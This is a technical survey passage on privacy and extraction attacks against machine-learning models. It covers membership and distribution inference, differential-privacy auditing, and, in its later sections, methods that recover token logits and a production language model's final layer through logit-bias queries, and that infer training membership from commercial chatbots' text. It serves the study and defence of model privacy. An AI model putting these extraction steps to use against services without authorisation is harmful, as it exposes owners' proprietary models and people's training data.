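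In tests by Tramèr and colleagues on the networks with one hidden layer, copying from labels alone took 20 times as many queries as copying from probabilities and produced a slightly worse copy. They also describe an attack on deep networks in which the substitute agreed with the target only about 80% of the time, but adversarial examples made with the substitute were very likely to fool the target. The label-only membership and face-reconstruction attacks in earlier sections used substitutes in the same way.

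Chen and colleagues propose a defence that distorts the probabilities so that training on them makes the copy worse. It relies on the observation that an attacker's queries cover the classes much more broadly than an ordinary user's. But if the most probable label stays correct, an attacker can discard the distorted numbers and train on the labels. Such a defence can therefore make copying at most as hard as it would be if the service returned only labels.

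A copy can agree with the target without having similar parameters, and recovering part of a network's parameters accurately does not guarantee a good copy. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined parameter extraction with training. They recovered the directions of as many neurons' weights as they could, then trained the rest of the network on labels. The extraction step used information that a real attacker would lack, including the target's internal activity and weights. On two very small artificial networks, the copies agreed with the target on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs. On two CIFAR-10 networks, they agreed on only 56.4% and 58.3%, which was still better than a copy made by training alone.

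## What the parameters add to the scores

Anyone who extracts or downloads a model has its parameters as well as its scores. By the simulation argument, this extra access can't weaken the best possible attack, but it may not strengthen it. It clearly helps with some secrets, as when neuron activity revealed patients' ethnicity and the scores did not. Many researchers believed that it made no difference for membership inference, and a proof supported that belief.

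### The proof that the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, worked out what the best possible membership attack would use. Their result depends on an assumption about training. Because training involves random choices, the same data can produce many different sets of parameters. They assume that the probability of ending up with the parameters θ is proportional to

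exp(−(ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)) / T),

where ℓ(θ, z) is the loss on record z, and T, the "temperature", describes how random the training is. Parameters with a low total loss on the training records are therefore more probable. Two sets of parameters with the same total loss are equally probable, however much they differ in other ways.

The rest of the proof is short. Adding the record z₁ to the training set multiplies the expression by exp(−ℓ(θ, z₁)/T), after which the probabilities must be rescaled to add up to one. The rescaling factor is the same for every θ. For an attacker who knows the other training records, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for membership is therefore

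(τ − ℓ(θ, z₁)) / T,

where τ is roughly the typical loss on z₁ among models trained without it. The parameters affect this only through the loss, which anyone who sees the probability of the true answer can calculate.

The sepsis patient's score of 0.8731 corresponds to a loss of 0.136. Suppose models trained without her typically have a loss of 0.313, which corresponds to their average logit of 1.0. At a temperature of 0.1, the observed loss is 5.9 times as probable if she was a member. At a temperature of 1, it is only 1.2 times as probable, because more randomness in training makes her membership harder to detect.

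The formula also explains why judging each record by its own standard, as LiRA does, works better than using a single threshold, since τ differs between records. It doesn't apply to an attacker who sees only labels and can't calculate the loss. Sablayrolles and colleagues suggested that their result might explain why nobody had reported a white-box attack that beat the best score-based attacks.

### Where the assumption fails

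In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) argue that ordinary training doesn't follow this distribution. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the parameters in steps, each based on a small random batch of records. The assumed distribution comes from a variant that shrinks its steps towards zero and adds specially designed noise. In practice, the steps stay fairly large and the noise comes from the choice of batches.

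The difference matters because the loss rises more steeply in some directions than in others. Suppose that moving the parameters a distance d from the minimum adds 50d² to the loss in one direction and 0.5d² in another. A move of 0.1 in the steep direction and a move of 1 in the flat direction then both add 0.5. If these two moves were equally probable, as the 2019 assumption implies, training would stray ten times as far along the flat direction. But the noise from the batches is also strongest in the steep directions, which roughly cancels the effect of the steepness, so stochastic gradient descent scatters the parameters about equally far in all directions. Their probability therefore depends mainly on their distance from the minimum, which an attacker can't calculate from the loss alone.

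The inverse-Hessian attack, which Suri and colleagues derived from this result, estimates two minima, one for the training set with the record and one for the same set without it. It then checks which is closer to the model's actual parameters:

1. The attacker calculates the gradient of the loss on the record, and the average gradient on all the other training records.
2. It calculates the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction, and inverts it.
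3. It multiplies the gradients by the inverted table, which turns slopes into distances. The results estimate how far the parameters are from the minimum without the record, and how far the record would shift that minimum.

If d₁ and d₀ are the distances to the minimum with and without the record, then the score is, apart from some very small terms,

ℓ / (1 + μ) − (n/λ)(d₁² − d₀²),

where n is the number of training records, λ is the step size and μ is the momentum, a setting that carries part of each step over into the next. A high score indicates a member. The plus sign in front of the loss looks wrong, since members tend to have low losses, but the second term normally outweighs the first.

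This derivation also depends on assumptions, mainly that a single record barely changes the curvature or the lowest achievable loss. Suri and colleagues expect this to be true of records that aren't outliers, but outliers are often the records most exposed to membership attacks.

### What the inverse-Hessian attack found

The inverse-Hessian attack did far better than LiRA on purchase data and about as well on two image datasets, although it used no shadow models and LiRA used 127. The table gives the share of members each attack found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

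| Attack | Access | Purchases | MNIST, odd or even | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Scores | 0.00% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| LiRA | Scores | 0.98% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Older Hessian-based attack | Parameters | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Inverse-Hessian attack | Parameters | 7.52% | 0.51% | 0.89% |

The older attack also had the parameters and did no better than guessing.

The comparison favors the new attack, which requires the attacker to know every other record in the training set. In a test on a smaller set of purchases, it found 19.1% of members with that knowledge, 4.2% when the attacker knew a random 90% of the other records, and 1.6% when the attacker knew 80%. LiRA found 2.8% without using any of those records. Suri and colleagues therefore present their method as a tool for auditors, who may have the whole training set, and do not claim it is a better attack for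 an outsider.

They also tested whether knowing all the other training records explains the inverse-Hessian attack's whole advantage. An attack on scores that trained 100 shadow models per record on all the other training records reached an AUC of 0.737, against 0.791 for the inverse-Hessian attack. A version of LiRA given the same knowledge reached only 0.633, worse than ordinary LiRA at 0.767. However, these two better-informed score attacks used only models trained without the target record, while ordinary LiRA also uses models trained with it. Nobody tested a score attack that used both kinds of model and knew the other records, so part of the advantage may still come from that knowledge.

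LiRA and the inverse-Hessian attack often identify different members. In a test at a false positive rate of about 30%, each flagged around 65% of members, but their results matched for only 44% of members, less than the 54% expected if the results had been independent.

### The size of the Hessian

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. The small purchase network, with 600 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and 100 classes, has about 22,500 parameters, so its Hessian has about 500 million entries. For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian would have a trillion entries and take up four terabytes at the usual 32-bit precision.

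The white-box attack took 43 minutes to calculate the table for the purchase network, then 0.16 seconds per record. LiRA needed 192 minutes to train its shadow models, then 0.07 seconds per record. For 1,000 records, the white-box attack is about four times as fast. An approximation that never builds the table was almost equally accurate, but took 85 seconds per record, or nearly ten days for 10,000 records.

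On a four-layer network trained on purchase data, the attack with the approximation found 0.16% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while LiRA found 9.1%. The Hessian of a trained network usually can't be inverted, so the attacker first adds a small constant to its curvatures. Raising that constant from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the attack's share to 12.1%, though LiRA still had the higher AUC (0.843 against 0.768). Suri and colleagues know of no way to choose the constant in advance.

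Their theorem contradicts the claim that scores are always enough, but they leave open how far the best possible attack on scores falls short of the best possible attack on parameters.

### The make-up of a training set

Distribution inference attacks try to learn about the training data as a whole, such as the share of women in it. A company might use one to learn what kinds of customers a competitor serves. For this type of attack, a method that uses only scores has beaten the strongest known method that uses parameters.

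*Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with the same first author, tests whether an attacker can tell a model trained on data that was half female from one trained on data with a different share of female records. The attacker trains 50 shadow models for each possibility and gives them the same inputs as the target. For pairs of shadow models, one of each kind, the attacker checks which model's probabilities are closer to the target's, then combines the results in a vote. The white-box attack trains a network to recognise the make-up of the data from the model's parameters. This network is designed to ignore the order of the neurons, which has no effect on the model.

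The table gives the average accuracy over a range of shares; guessing would be right half the time. In the label columns, the attacker treats each label as a probability of 99%. In the second label column, the attacker also averages the labels of ten noisy copies of each input.

| What the attacker infers | One label | Ten noisy copies | Scores | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women, from an income model | 77.3% | 80.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
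| Share of women, from a smile detector | 77.8% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 68.4% |
| Share of younger patients, from a model that predicts sex from hand X-rays | 96.3% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 75.2% |

In two of the three cases, even single labels gave better results than the parameters. The attack on scores had higher average accuracy than the attack on parameters in nine of the twelve combinations of task and hidden share. By the simulation argument, these results reflect the weakness of the white-box method. Suri and colleagues suggest that the method's second network has too much to learn, because it must find the relevant pattern among all the parameters of a few shadow models.

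The white-box attack was clearly better in two cases, both involving a model that detects whether a person's mouth is open. For the share of people with wavy hair, accuracy was 86.1% with parameters and 62.1% with scores. For the share with high cheekbones, it was 88.6% with parameters and 76.7% with scores. Wavy hair has almost no correlation with an open mouth, so it may have influenced the network's inner layers while hardly affecting its answers. That can't be the full explanation, because high cheekbones do correlate with an open mouth.

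Suri and colleagues compare attacks by calculating how many randomly drawn training records would let someone guess equally well. For the smile detector, the attack using scores was equivalent to about three records, and the attack using single labels to between one and two. The attacker has little information to learn, which helps to explain why labels are enough.

An attacker with the parameters also knows what kind of model the target is, and can build shadow models of exactly the same kind. On the income data, the attack on scores was right 86.9% of the time when the shadow models were similar in complexity to the target, and 72.7% when they weren't.

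### Audits of the same privacy promise

Differential privacy offers another way to measure how much access helps an attacker. Training a model with a guarantee of ε = 4 should place the same limit on every attacker, whatever they can see. An auditor can test how close attacks come to that limit with and without access to the model's internals.

The auditor trains models with and without a chosen record, called a canary, and runs a membership attack on them. If the attack flags 50% of the models trained with the canary and 1% of the others, ε must be at least log(50), or about 3.9, before allowing for sampling error. A stronger attack might raise this lower bound. Some newer audits save time by putting many canaries into a single model, each with a 50% chance of inclusion.

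The standard method for differentially private training limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise at every step. A white-box auditor of this method often observes every step and inserts artificial gradients, which is far more access than a downloaded model gives. A black-box auditor sees only the finished model's outputs.

Liu and Xiong (2025), in *UniAud*, report that for a privacy guarantee of ε = 4, earlier audits with a single training run found an ε of about 1.3 from outputs and about 2.2 with white-box access. Their own black-box method came close to the white-box figure. It trains a model on random inputs with random labels, which the model can only memorise. The attacker then compares the loss for each input's original label with the loss for a freshly drawn one, so that an unusually easy input isn't mistaken for a member.

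The choice of canaries made a large difference. At a promised ε of 8, a black-box audit of one image network found an ε of 0.19 with ordinary photographs as canaries and 1.22 with mislabelled ones. The new method found 3.78 on a network chosen for the purpose. Much of the apparent benefit of internal access therefore came from comparing it with weak black-box audits. The number of canaries also limits the ε an audit can prove. With 2,000 canaries, guessing every one correctly would prove an ε of only 6.45.

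In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) got closer to the limit guaranteed by differential privacy by choosing the parameters from which training starts. They could do this because that guarantee must hold for any starting parameters. They first trained a network without privacy on similar data, so that ordinary records had little further effect on it and the canary's effect was easier to detect. Their attack then used only the finished model's loss on the canary.

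With a guaranteed ε of 10, this method measured an ε of 7.21 on 1,000 MNIST digits and 6.95 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On the full sets of 30,000 and 25,000 images, it measured 6.48 and 4.96, compared with 3.41 and 0.69 from a random starting point. Because ε is a logarithm, the gap between 7.21 and 10 is larger than it looks. An ε of 7.21 allows a likelihood ratio of about 1,350, while an ε of 10 allows about 22,000.

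These audits used all the training records in every step. Most training uses random batches, and Annamalai and De Cristofaro leave open whether a black-box audit can get close to the promised limit in that case.

### A correction from October 2026

Many of these bounds are less certain than they appeared. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that auditors often try many thresholds for their attack and report the highest bound, which can be high partly by chance. In simulations where the true value was known, bounds with a claimed confidence of 95% were too high in up to 19.4% of audits, instead of 5%.

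One of the corrections they tested divides the results into five parts, chooses the threshold on one part and calculates the bound on the other four. It repeats this for each part, using a stricter confidence level to allow for the five attempts. Dorseuil and colleagues re-ran several published audits and compared the original calculation with the best of the valid ones. The table gives four results for a promised ε of 4.

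| What the auditor does | Original calculation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Queries the finished model | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Queries the finished model after choosing its starting parameters | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| Compares starting and final parameters, and inserts gradients | 3.31 | 3.01 |
| Watches every step and inserts gradients | 3.11 | 1.84 |

The first audit had already chosen its threshold on separate results, so a more efficient calculation raised its bound. The other three bounds fell. Correction also lowered the white-box bounds in two audits that each used a single training run, from 2.04 to 1.67 and from 2.69 to 2.13.

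The corrected bounds don't rise steadily with access. An auditor who could only query the model, but had chosen its initial parameters, obtained a higher bound than one who observed every training step. The four audits used different models and data, so they don't isolate the effect of access, but they indicate that other choices can matter more than access.

The second row comes from a re-run of an experiment by Annamalai and De Cristofaro that trained only a network's last layer. At a promised ε of 10, the bound fell from 9.14 to 8.06. Dorseuil and colleagues did not re-run the experiments that produced the figures of 7.21 and 6.95. Those experiments chose their thresholds in the same way, so the figures lack a guaranteed confidence level. The figures may still be sound, because the experiments used 100 models with the canary and 100 without, and in simulations of that size the uncorrected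 bounds were too high less than 5% of the time. The problem got worse with larger samples. The corrections also lower the bounds more than necessary.

### Rounding the weights instead of the answers

Owners often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Engineers call both this and the binning of outputs quantization, but the two give an attacker different information. A model with rounded weights can still return scores with any number of digits the owner chooses, and publishing the rounded weights still gives attackers white-box access.

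Suppose the hospital rounds all four parameters of the sepsis model to the nearest 0.025. The weights for lactate and breathing rate stay at 0.9 and 0.15, the weight for age falls from 0.03 to 0.025, and the constant changes from −7.191 to −7.2. The 71-year-old's logit falls from 1.929 to 1.565 and her probability from 0.8731 to 0.8271, which is still "high risk". Every patient's score changes, but a 71-year-old loses that label only if the original probability was between 0.70 and 0.77.

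Mild rounding of the weights therefore hardly affects attacks that use one label per record. If rounding changes the labels of 1% of members and 1% of non-members, the gap attack's advantage can change by at most two percentage points. Distances to the boundary are less stable. The patient's lactate is 1.202 above the point where the original model drops the "high risk" label, but only 0.797 above the corresponding point in the rounded model. An attacker who measures distances can allow for this by rounding the shadow models in the same way.

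Rounding a model's weights can even make them easier to extract. An attacker who solves the rounded model's equations using scores with three decimals gets a lactate weight of 0.905. If the attacker knows that every weight is a multiple of 0.025, they can correct this to the true value, 0.9.

Rounding the weights can't help the best possible membership attack, by the data-processing inequality, which Farokhi and Kaafar applied to this case. This assumes that the rounding rule, like the cut-offs for bins, doesn't depend on the private data. The inequality doesn't show whether rounded weights or the original model's scores help an attacker more, since neither can be calculated from the other. An owner who publishes a rounded copy and sells scores from the original gives attackers both.

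How much rounding protects patients depends on the number of weights. Suppose adding one patient to the training data moves each weight by 0.0001. If weights are rounded to steps of 0.025, each has a 0.4% chance of being rounded differently. A model with four weights would almost certainly look the same with or without the patient, but in a network with a million weights, about 4,000 would differ. An attacker who knew all the other records and could repeat the training exactly could tell whether the published model included the patient. In practice, the randomness of training hides much of this difference, but rounding alone doesn't remove it.

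## Language models: text, token probabilities and open weights

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of a word. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has about 100,000. Given some text, the model computes a logit for every token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The service picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

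For a language model, generated text is a series of hard labels, token probabilities are the scores, and open weights are the full parameters. A label chosen from 100,000 possible tokens carries up to 16.6 bits, compared with up to 1 bit for "sepsis" or "no sepsis". Services also often sample each token according to its probability, so an attacker can estimate the probabilities by repeating a query, as with any classifier that samples its answers.

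### Finding probabilities with a logit bias

A more precise method needs the logit bias, a number that several services have let customers add to the logit of any token, for instance to keep unwanted words out of the text. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used this setting to work out the probabilities from the chosen tokens alone.

Suppose a medical model continues the text "The patient was admitted with", and only four tokens are possible: "sepsis" (0.60), "pneumonia" (0.25), "fever" (0.10) and "stroke" (0.05). The attacker sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model always returns "sepsis". It then adds a bias to "pneumonia" and bisects to find the smallest bias that changes the answer. This is 0.875, the gap between the two logits, or log(0.60/0.25). The same search gives 1.792 for "fever" and 2.485 for "stroke". If bᵢ is the smallest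 bias for token i, and zero for the token that wins without help, then

pᵢ = e^(−bᵢ) / (e^(−b₁) + e^(−b₂) + …).

In the example, the denominator is 1 + 0.417 + 0.167 + 0.083 = 1.667, so "sepsis" has a probability of 1/1.667 = 0.60. The attacker adds the bias directly to the logits, so the bias also gives their scale, which labels alone do not reveal.

The search takes far fewer queries if the service also returns a few probabilities. If it returns the logarithms of the five largest, the attacker can add a large bias B to four tokens at once, which pushes them into the top five alongside R, the token that usually ranks first. The original logit of a biased token i minus that of R is yᵢ − y_R − B, where y is a returned logarithm. With a bias of 10 on "stroke", the returned logarithms differ by 7.515, so the original gap is −2.485, as before.

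*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) compared several such methods. Precision in the table is the number of binary digits on which the recovered and true logits agree.

| What the attacker sees and controls | Queries per token | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities, any bias | 0.25 | 23.0 bits |
| Top log-probability only, bias of 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 bits |
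| Chosen token only, bisecting one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 bits |
| Chosen token only, best method | 3.7 | 18.0 bits |

The method in the second row works without the token of interest appearing in the answer. Lowering the logit of "pneumonia" by 1 raises the probability of "sepsis" from 0.60 to 0.713, because the probabilities must still add up to one. An attacker can calculate the original probability of "pneumonia" from the size of this rise. For a very rare token the rise is tiny, which explains the poor precision. The best method in the last row adds biases to many tokens at once, so each answer narrows the range for several of them.

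For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, hiding the probabilities but keeping the bias raises the number of queries needed for one full list from 25,000 to 370,000. The cost rises from about 13 cents to $1.85 at the price that *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) assumes for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper estimates that plain bisection would take 800,000 queries, but this seems too low. Halving a range of 100 until it is a millionth wide takes about 27 steps per token, or 2.7 million queries for the full list.

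### One layer of a production model

Full lists of logits also reveal information about the model's parameters. The last step of a typical language model multiplies the hidden state, a list of h numbers, by a matrix W that has one row per token. If h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, all 100,000 logits are computed from 4,096 numbers, so they can't all vary independently. Once an attacker has 4,096 linearly independent lists of logits, every further list is a weighted sum of them.

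The attacker can therefore find h, the width of the model, by collecting lists for random prompts until new ones are linear combinations of earlier ones. To find W, the attacker puts the lists side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. This matrix equals W × H, where H contains the unknown hidden states. Singular value decomposition of Q then gives W × G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix that mixes the columns of W. The attacker then knows the last layer except for G.

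Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on OpenAI's models in early 2024, with the company's permission. They recovered the last layers of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and found the models' widths to be 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI confirmed the results. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found only the width, for $200 and $800, and agreed not to publish it. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would have cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

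Finlayson and colleagues independently attacked another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and did publish an estimate of its width. Their measurements suggested a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and about 500 faulty outputs would explain the difference. However, OpenAI doesn't always use powers of two. Carlini and colleagues found a width of 1,536 for another of its models, babbage-002. A width of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fit the GPT-3.5 Turbo measurements without any faulty outputs.

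With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, the last layer would have about 410 million parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for an extracted last layer and no obvious way to extract the layers below it. The methods that extract whole small networks don't work on language models, partly because an attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount.

The lists of logits themselves are more useful for privacy attacks. Once an attacker has 4,096 of them, they can calculate any new list from just 4,096 of its 100,000 logits. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this takes about 800 queries per list when the service returns the top five probabilities. When the service returns only the chosen token, it would take about 15,000, at 3.7 queries per logit. One person could collect the first 4,096 lists and publish them for everyone else to use.

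The set of logit lists a model can produce also identifies the model. In a test on Pythia, a family of open models, a list of logits fitted only the version that had produced it, not the versions saved just before and after. A customer of a service could use this to discover that it runs a particular open model. They could then download the parameters for free, unless the service's owner had trained the model further.

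### What services changed

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI appeared to rely on the attack being too expensive for anyone who could see only the chosen tokens. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from requesting probabilities together with an option that repeated the prompt. That combination had let attackers get probabilities for every token of a text they supplied.

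Removing the logit bias altogether is more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that recovers a full list without it, but removing it would take away a useful way for customers to control the text. Sampling still reveals the common tokens, but an attacker needs about 1,000 draws to see a one-in-a-thousand token once. Raising the temperature would help the attacker, because it makes rare tokens more frequent by a known formula. At a temperature of 2, "sepsis" is only 3.5 times as likely as "stroke" instead of 12 times. Carlini and colleagues warn that an unrestricted temperature setting could leak logits in this way.

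Researchers now usually assume that an outsider gets only text from a commercial model. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, September 2026) makes this assumption for GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all queried through their official interfaces. However, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) notes that some of the OpenAI models attacked in the study returned a limited number of probabilities. Access to probabilities differs between models and has changed several times, so a claim that a company "hides its probabilities" is reliable only if the current documentation for the exact model supports it.

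### Membership from generated text

Most membership attacks on language models start from perplexity, which is e raised to minus the average log-probability of a text's tokens. Like the loss, perplexity is low when the model predicts the text well, and a low value is a sign that the text was in the training data. Calculating perplexity requires token probabilities, so an attacker who sees only the model's text output has to estimate perplexity or find a substitute.

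Label-only attacks that work on image classifiers work poorly on pre-trained language models. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tried three attacks that replace words, swap them, or translate the text into another language and back, and then compare the model's continuations. On four open models, the AUC was between 0.47 and 0.51, no better than guessing. They suggest that a language model sees most of its training texts only once or a few times, so it is barely more stable on them than on other texts. Changing even one word is too large a change to measure such a small difference.

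Their own attack, PETAL, estimates the perplexity from how close the model's guesses are to the real words:

1. The attacker gives the target the first token of the text, then the first two, and so on, and keeps only the first token of each answer.
2. It measures how similar in meaning each generated token is to the real next token, using a small network that turns words into lists of numbers.
3. It runs the same text through GPT-2 XL, an older open model, and fits a straight line that converts similarity into log-probability.
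4. It applies the line to the target's similarities and averages the results.

If the text continues with "pneumonia" and the target generates "sepsis", PETAL treats the similarity between the two words as evidence that "pneumonia" also had a fairly high probability. He et al. found a correlation of 0.765 between similarity and log-probability. They use only the first token of each answer because later tokens build on earlier mistakes. The attack weakened steadily as they used more tokens per answer, up to 16.

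N-gram coverage, Hallinan and colleagues' method, uses those longer continuations. The attacker gives the model the first half of a text, samples 50 or 100 continuations, and calculates for each one the share of words in the real second half that belong to phrases also found in the continuation. Suppose the real text is "she was treated with fluids and antibiotics and went home on the fourth day", and the model generates "was treated with fluids and antibiotics but died on the fourth day". If a phrase must have at least three words, ten of the fourteen words count, so the coverage is 71%. The attacker can take the highest coverage among the continuations, since even one close reproduction is strong evidence that the model was trained on the text.

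WPMIA, the method of Niu and colleagues, samples the next word many times at each position. With few samples, simply counting how often a word appears would give a poor estimate of its probability. A word with a probability of 0.05, for example, is missing from ten samples 60% of the time. Its estimated probability is then zero, which the method replaces with a hundred-millionth so that it can take the logarithm. The log-probability becomes −18.4 instead of −3.0, which is enough to distort the average for a whole paragraph.

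WPMIA therefore gives partial credit for similar words. A sampled word counts as e^((s − 1)/0.2), where s is its similarity to the real one. An exact match counts as 1, a similarity of 0.8 as 0.37 and a similarity of 0.5 as 0.08. The results vary much less from sample to sample, but they aren't true probabilities because the credits for all possible words needn't add up to one.

The attack then repeats the estimate with other texts placed in front of the candidate: seven that were probably in the training data, and separately seven that probably weren't. If L is the average log-probability, the score is

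(L with non-members in front − L with members in front) / L with nothing in front.

Suppose the three values for a candidate are −2.3, −1.9 and −2.0. The score is the first value minus the second, divided by the third, or −0.4 / −2.0 = 0.2. If the model hasn't seen the candidate text, the texts in front of it should have less effect, so the score should be nearer zero.

The next table compares the three methods with attacks that use token probabilities. WikiMIA consists of Wikipedia extracts, and MIMIR contains texts from the Pile, a public collection that the Pythia models were trained on. The last column gives the best probability-based attack in each study.

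| Text-only attack | Target | Test texts | AUC from text | AUC from perplexity | Best AUC from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETAL | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | WikiMIA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| PETAL | Pythia, 6.9 billion | MIMIR, average of seven subjects | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| N-gram coverage | LLaMA, 65 billion | WikiMIA | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| WPMIA | Pythia, 6.9 billion | WikiMIA | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
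| WPMIA | Pythia, 6.9 billion | MIMIR, average of seven subjects | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The gap between PETAL and the perplexity attack is a little larger at low false positive rates. At a 1% false positive rate on MIMIR, PETAL found 14.4% of members and the perplexity attack found 16.9%.

WPMIA also worked on commercial models. On a later version of WikiMIA, with ten samples per word, its AUC was 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.66 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For GPT-5-Chat, it flagged 67% of members at a 5% false positive rate. Each text of about 35 words took roughly 1,000 queries, which cost $1.18 on GPT-5-Chat. PETAL cost $0.003 for a text of 128 tokens on an older OpenAI model, according to He et al., and its AUC there was 0.67.

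Attacks work better on data used for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. On a version of Llama 3.2 fine-tuned on medical conversations, PETAL had an AUC of 0.87 and perplexity had 0.86. On a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions, N-gram coverage had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.92 for perplexity.

### Old articles and new ones

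WikiMIA counts articles written before 2017 as members and articles written after the model's release, or in 2023, as non-members. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models were trained on, so a date is often the only guide. But the two groups also differ in subject. An attack could score well by detecting that a model has less information about recent events, without detecting whether it was trained on a particular text. If so, the close match between text and probabilities in the table would mean only that attacks using either one can separate articles about older events from articles about recent ones.

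He et al. reply that separating training texts from later texts is useful in practice. This is a weak defence, because anyone who holds a text usually knows roughly when it was written. The dates alone show, for example, that a model released in 2023 did not train on an article from 2024.

One of the attacks they tested subtracts the target's perplexity from GPT-2 XL's, to adjust for texts that are hard for any model to predict. On WikiMIA, this lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.50 for Pythia, and to between 0.40 and 0.45 for three other models. An AUC clearly below 0.5 means that the newer articles raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity more than they raised the target's. GPT-2 XL's training data excluded Wikipedia, so it was trained on neither the older nor the newer articles, and the newer ones must be harder to predict.

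This matters particularly for PETAL, which fits a separate line to each text using GPT-2 XL. Because a line fitted by ordinary regression passes through the average of its points, PETAL's score is GPT-2 XL's average log-probability for the text, plus a correction for how much closer the target's guesses were to the text than GPT-2 XL's. If both models guess equally well, the correction is zero and the target has no influence on the result. Some of PETAL's success on WikiMIA probably comes from GPT-2 XL.

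Hallinan and colleagues tested the objection more directly by building a dataset from two versions of the same articles. The members are summaries as they stood at the end of 2016, and the non-members are the same summaries after edits in 2024 or later. The table compares this dataset with WikiMIA-24, which uses different articles for the two groups.

| Target | Attack | Different articles | Same articles, two versions |
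|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | N-gram coverage | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | N-gram coverage | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | N-gram coverage | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | Perplexity | 0.74 | 0.57 |

For the two GPT models, nearly all the apparent success disappeared. The second set may be too strict, since an edited summary can still contain many sentences that the model saw in the old version. But an attack can still work on this set. On LLaMA, n-gram coverage did as well as before, presumably because it looks for exact wording, and overtook perplexity. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that membership inference works less well on newer models such as GPT-4o. On the matched articles GPT-4o does have a lower AUC than the GPT-3.5 models, but on WikiMIA-24 its AUC is much higher than theirs, so the conclusion depends on the choice of test.

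WPMIA is even more exposed to the problem because the texts it places in front of each candidate come from the same test set. On WikiMIA, the member texts are old articles and the non-member texts are new ones, so the score may measure which period a candidate fits better. Without these texts, WPMIA's AUC on Pythia was 0.59, slightly below the 0.64 from actual perplexity. The non-member texts raised it to 0.75 and the member texts to 0.85. On MIMIR, where both groups come from the same collection, the full method did no better than perplexity. ReCaLL, an attack that uses probabilities and places only non-members in front, shows the same pattern, with 0.86 on WikiMIA and 0.73 on MIMIR. If these methods amplified a trace of training, they should have helped on both sets.

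Niu and colleagues tested how much the choice of texts matters. When they swapped the labels of six of the fourteen texts, the AUC fell to 0.49. It was 0.57 with correctly labelled texts from GitHub, a site for computer code, and 0.75 with artificial texts. They conclude that the texts placed in front of the candidate must match its subject area. One would also expect this if the method detected differences of period or subject.

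On MIMIR's mathematics problems, perplexity had an AUC of 0.91 for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 0.86 for one with 6.9 billion. Larger models generally memorise more, so memorisation should produce the opposite trend. On ordinary web pages, where training and non-training text are harder to tell apart, PETAL and perplexity both had an AUC of 0.54 for the larger model.

Access levels are easier to compare when the same attack idea works with both text and probabilities. On Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, ReCaLL, which uses probabilities, had an AUC of 0.91, while WPMIA, which uses sampled text, had 0.66 on the same articles. WPMIA had only ten samples per word, and on Pythia, raising the number from 10 to 100 increased its AUC from 0.68 to 0.84. On OPT, an older model, WPMIA did better than ReCaLL, with 0.89 against 0.78, but it placed both member and non-member text before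 the candidate, while ReCaLL used only one kind. The comparison didn't include a probability-based attack that uses both, although one exists. These figures suggest that text can replace probabilities if the attacker draws enough samples, but they don't establish how much either reveals about training.

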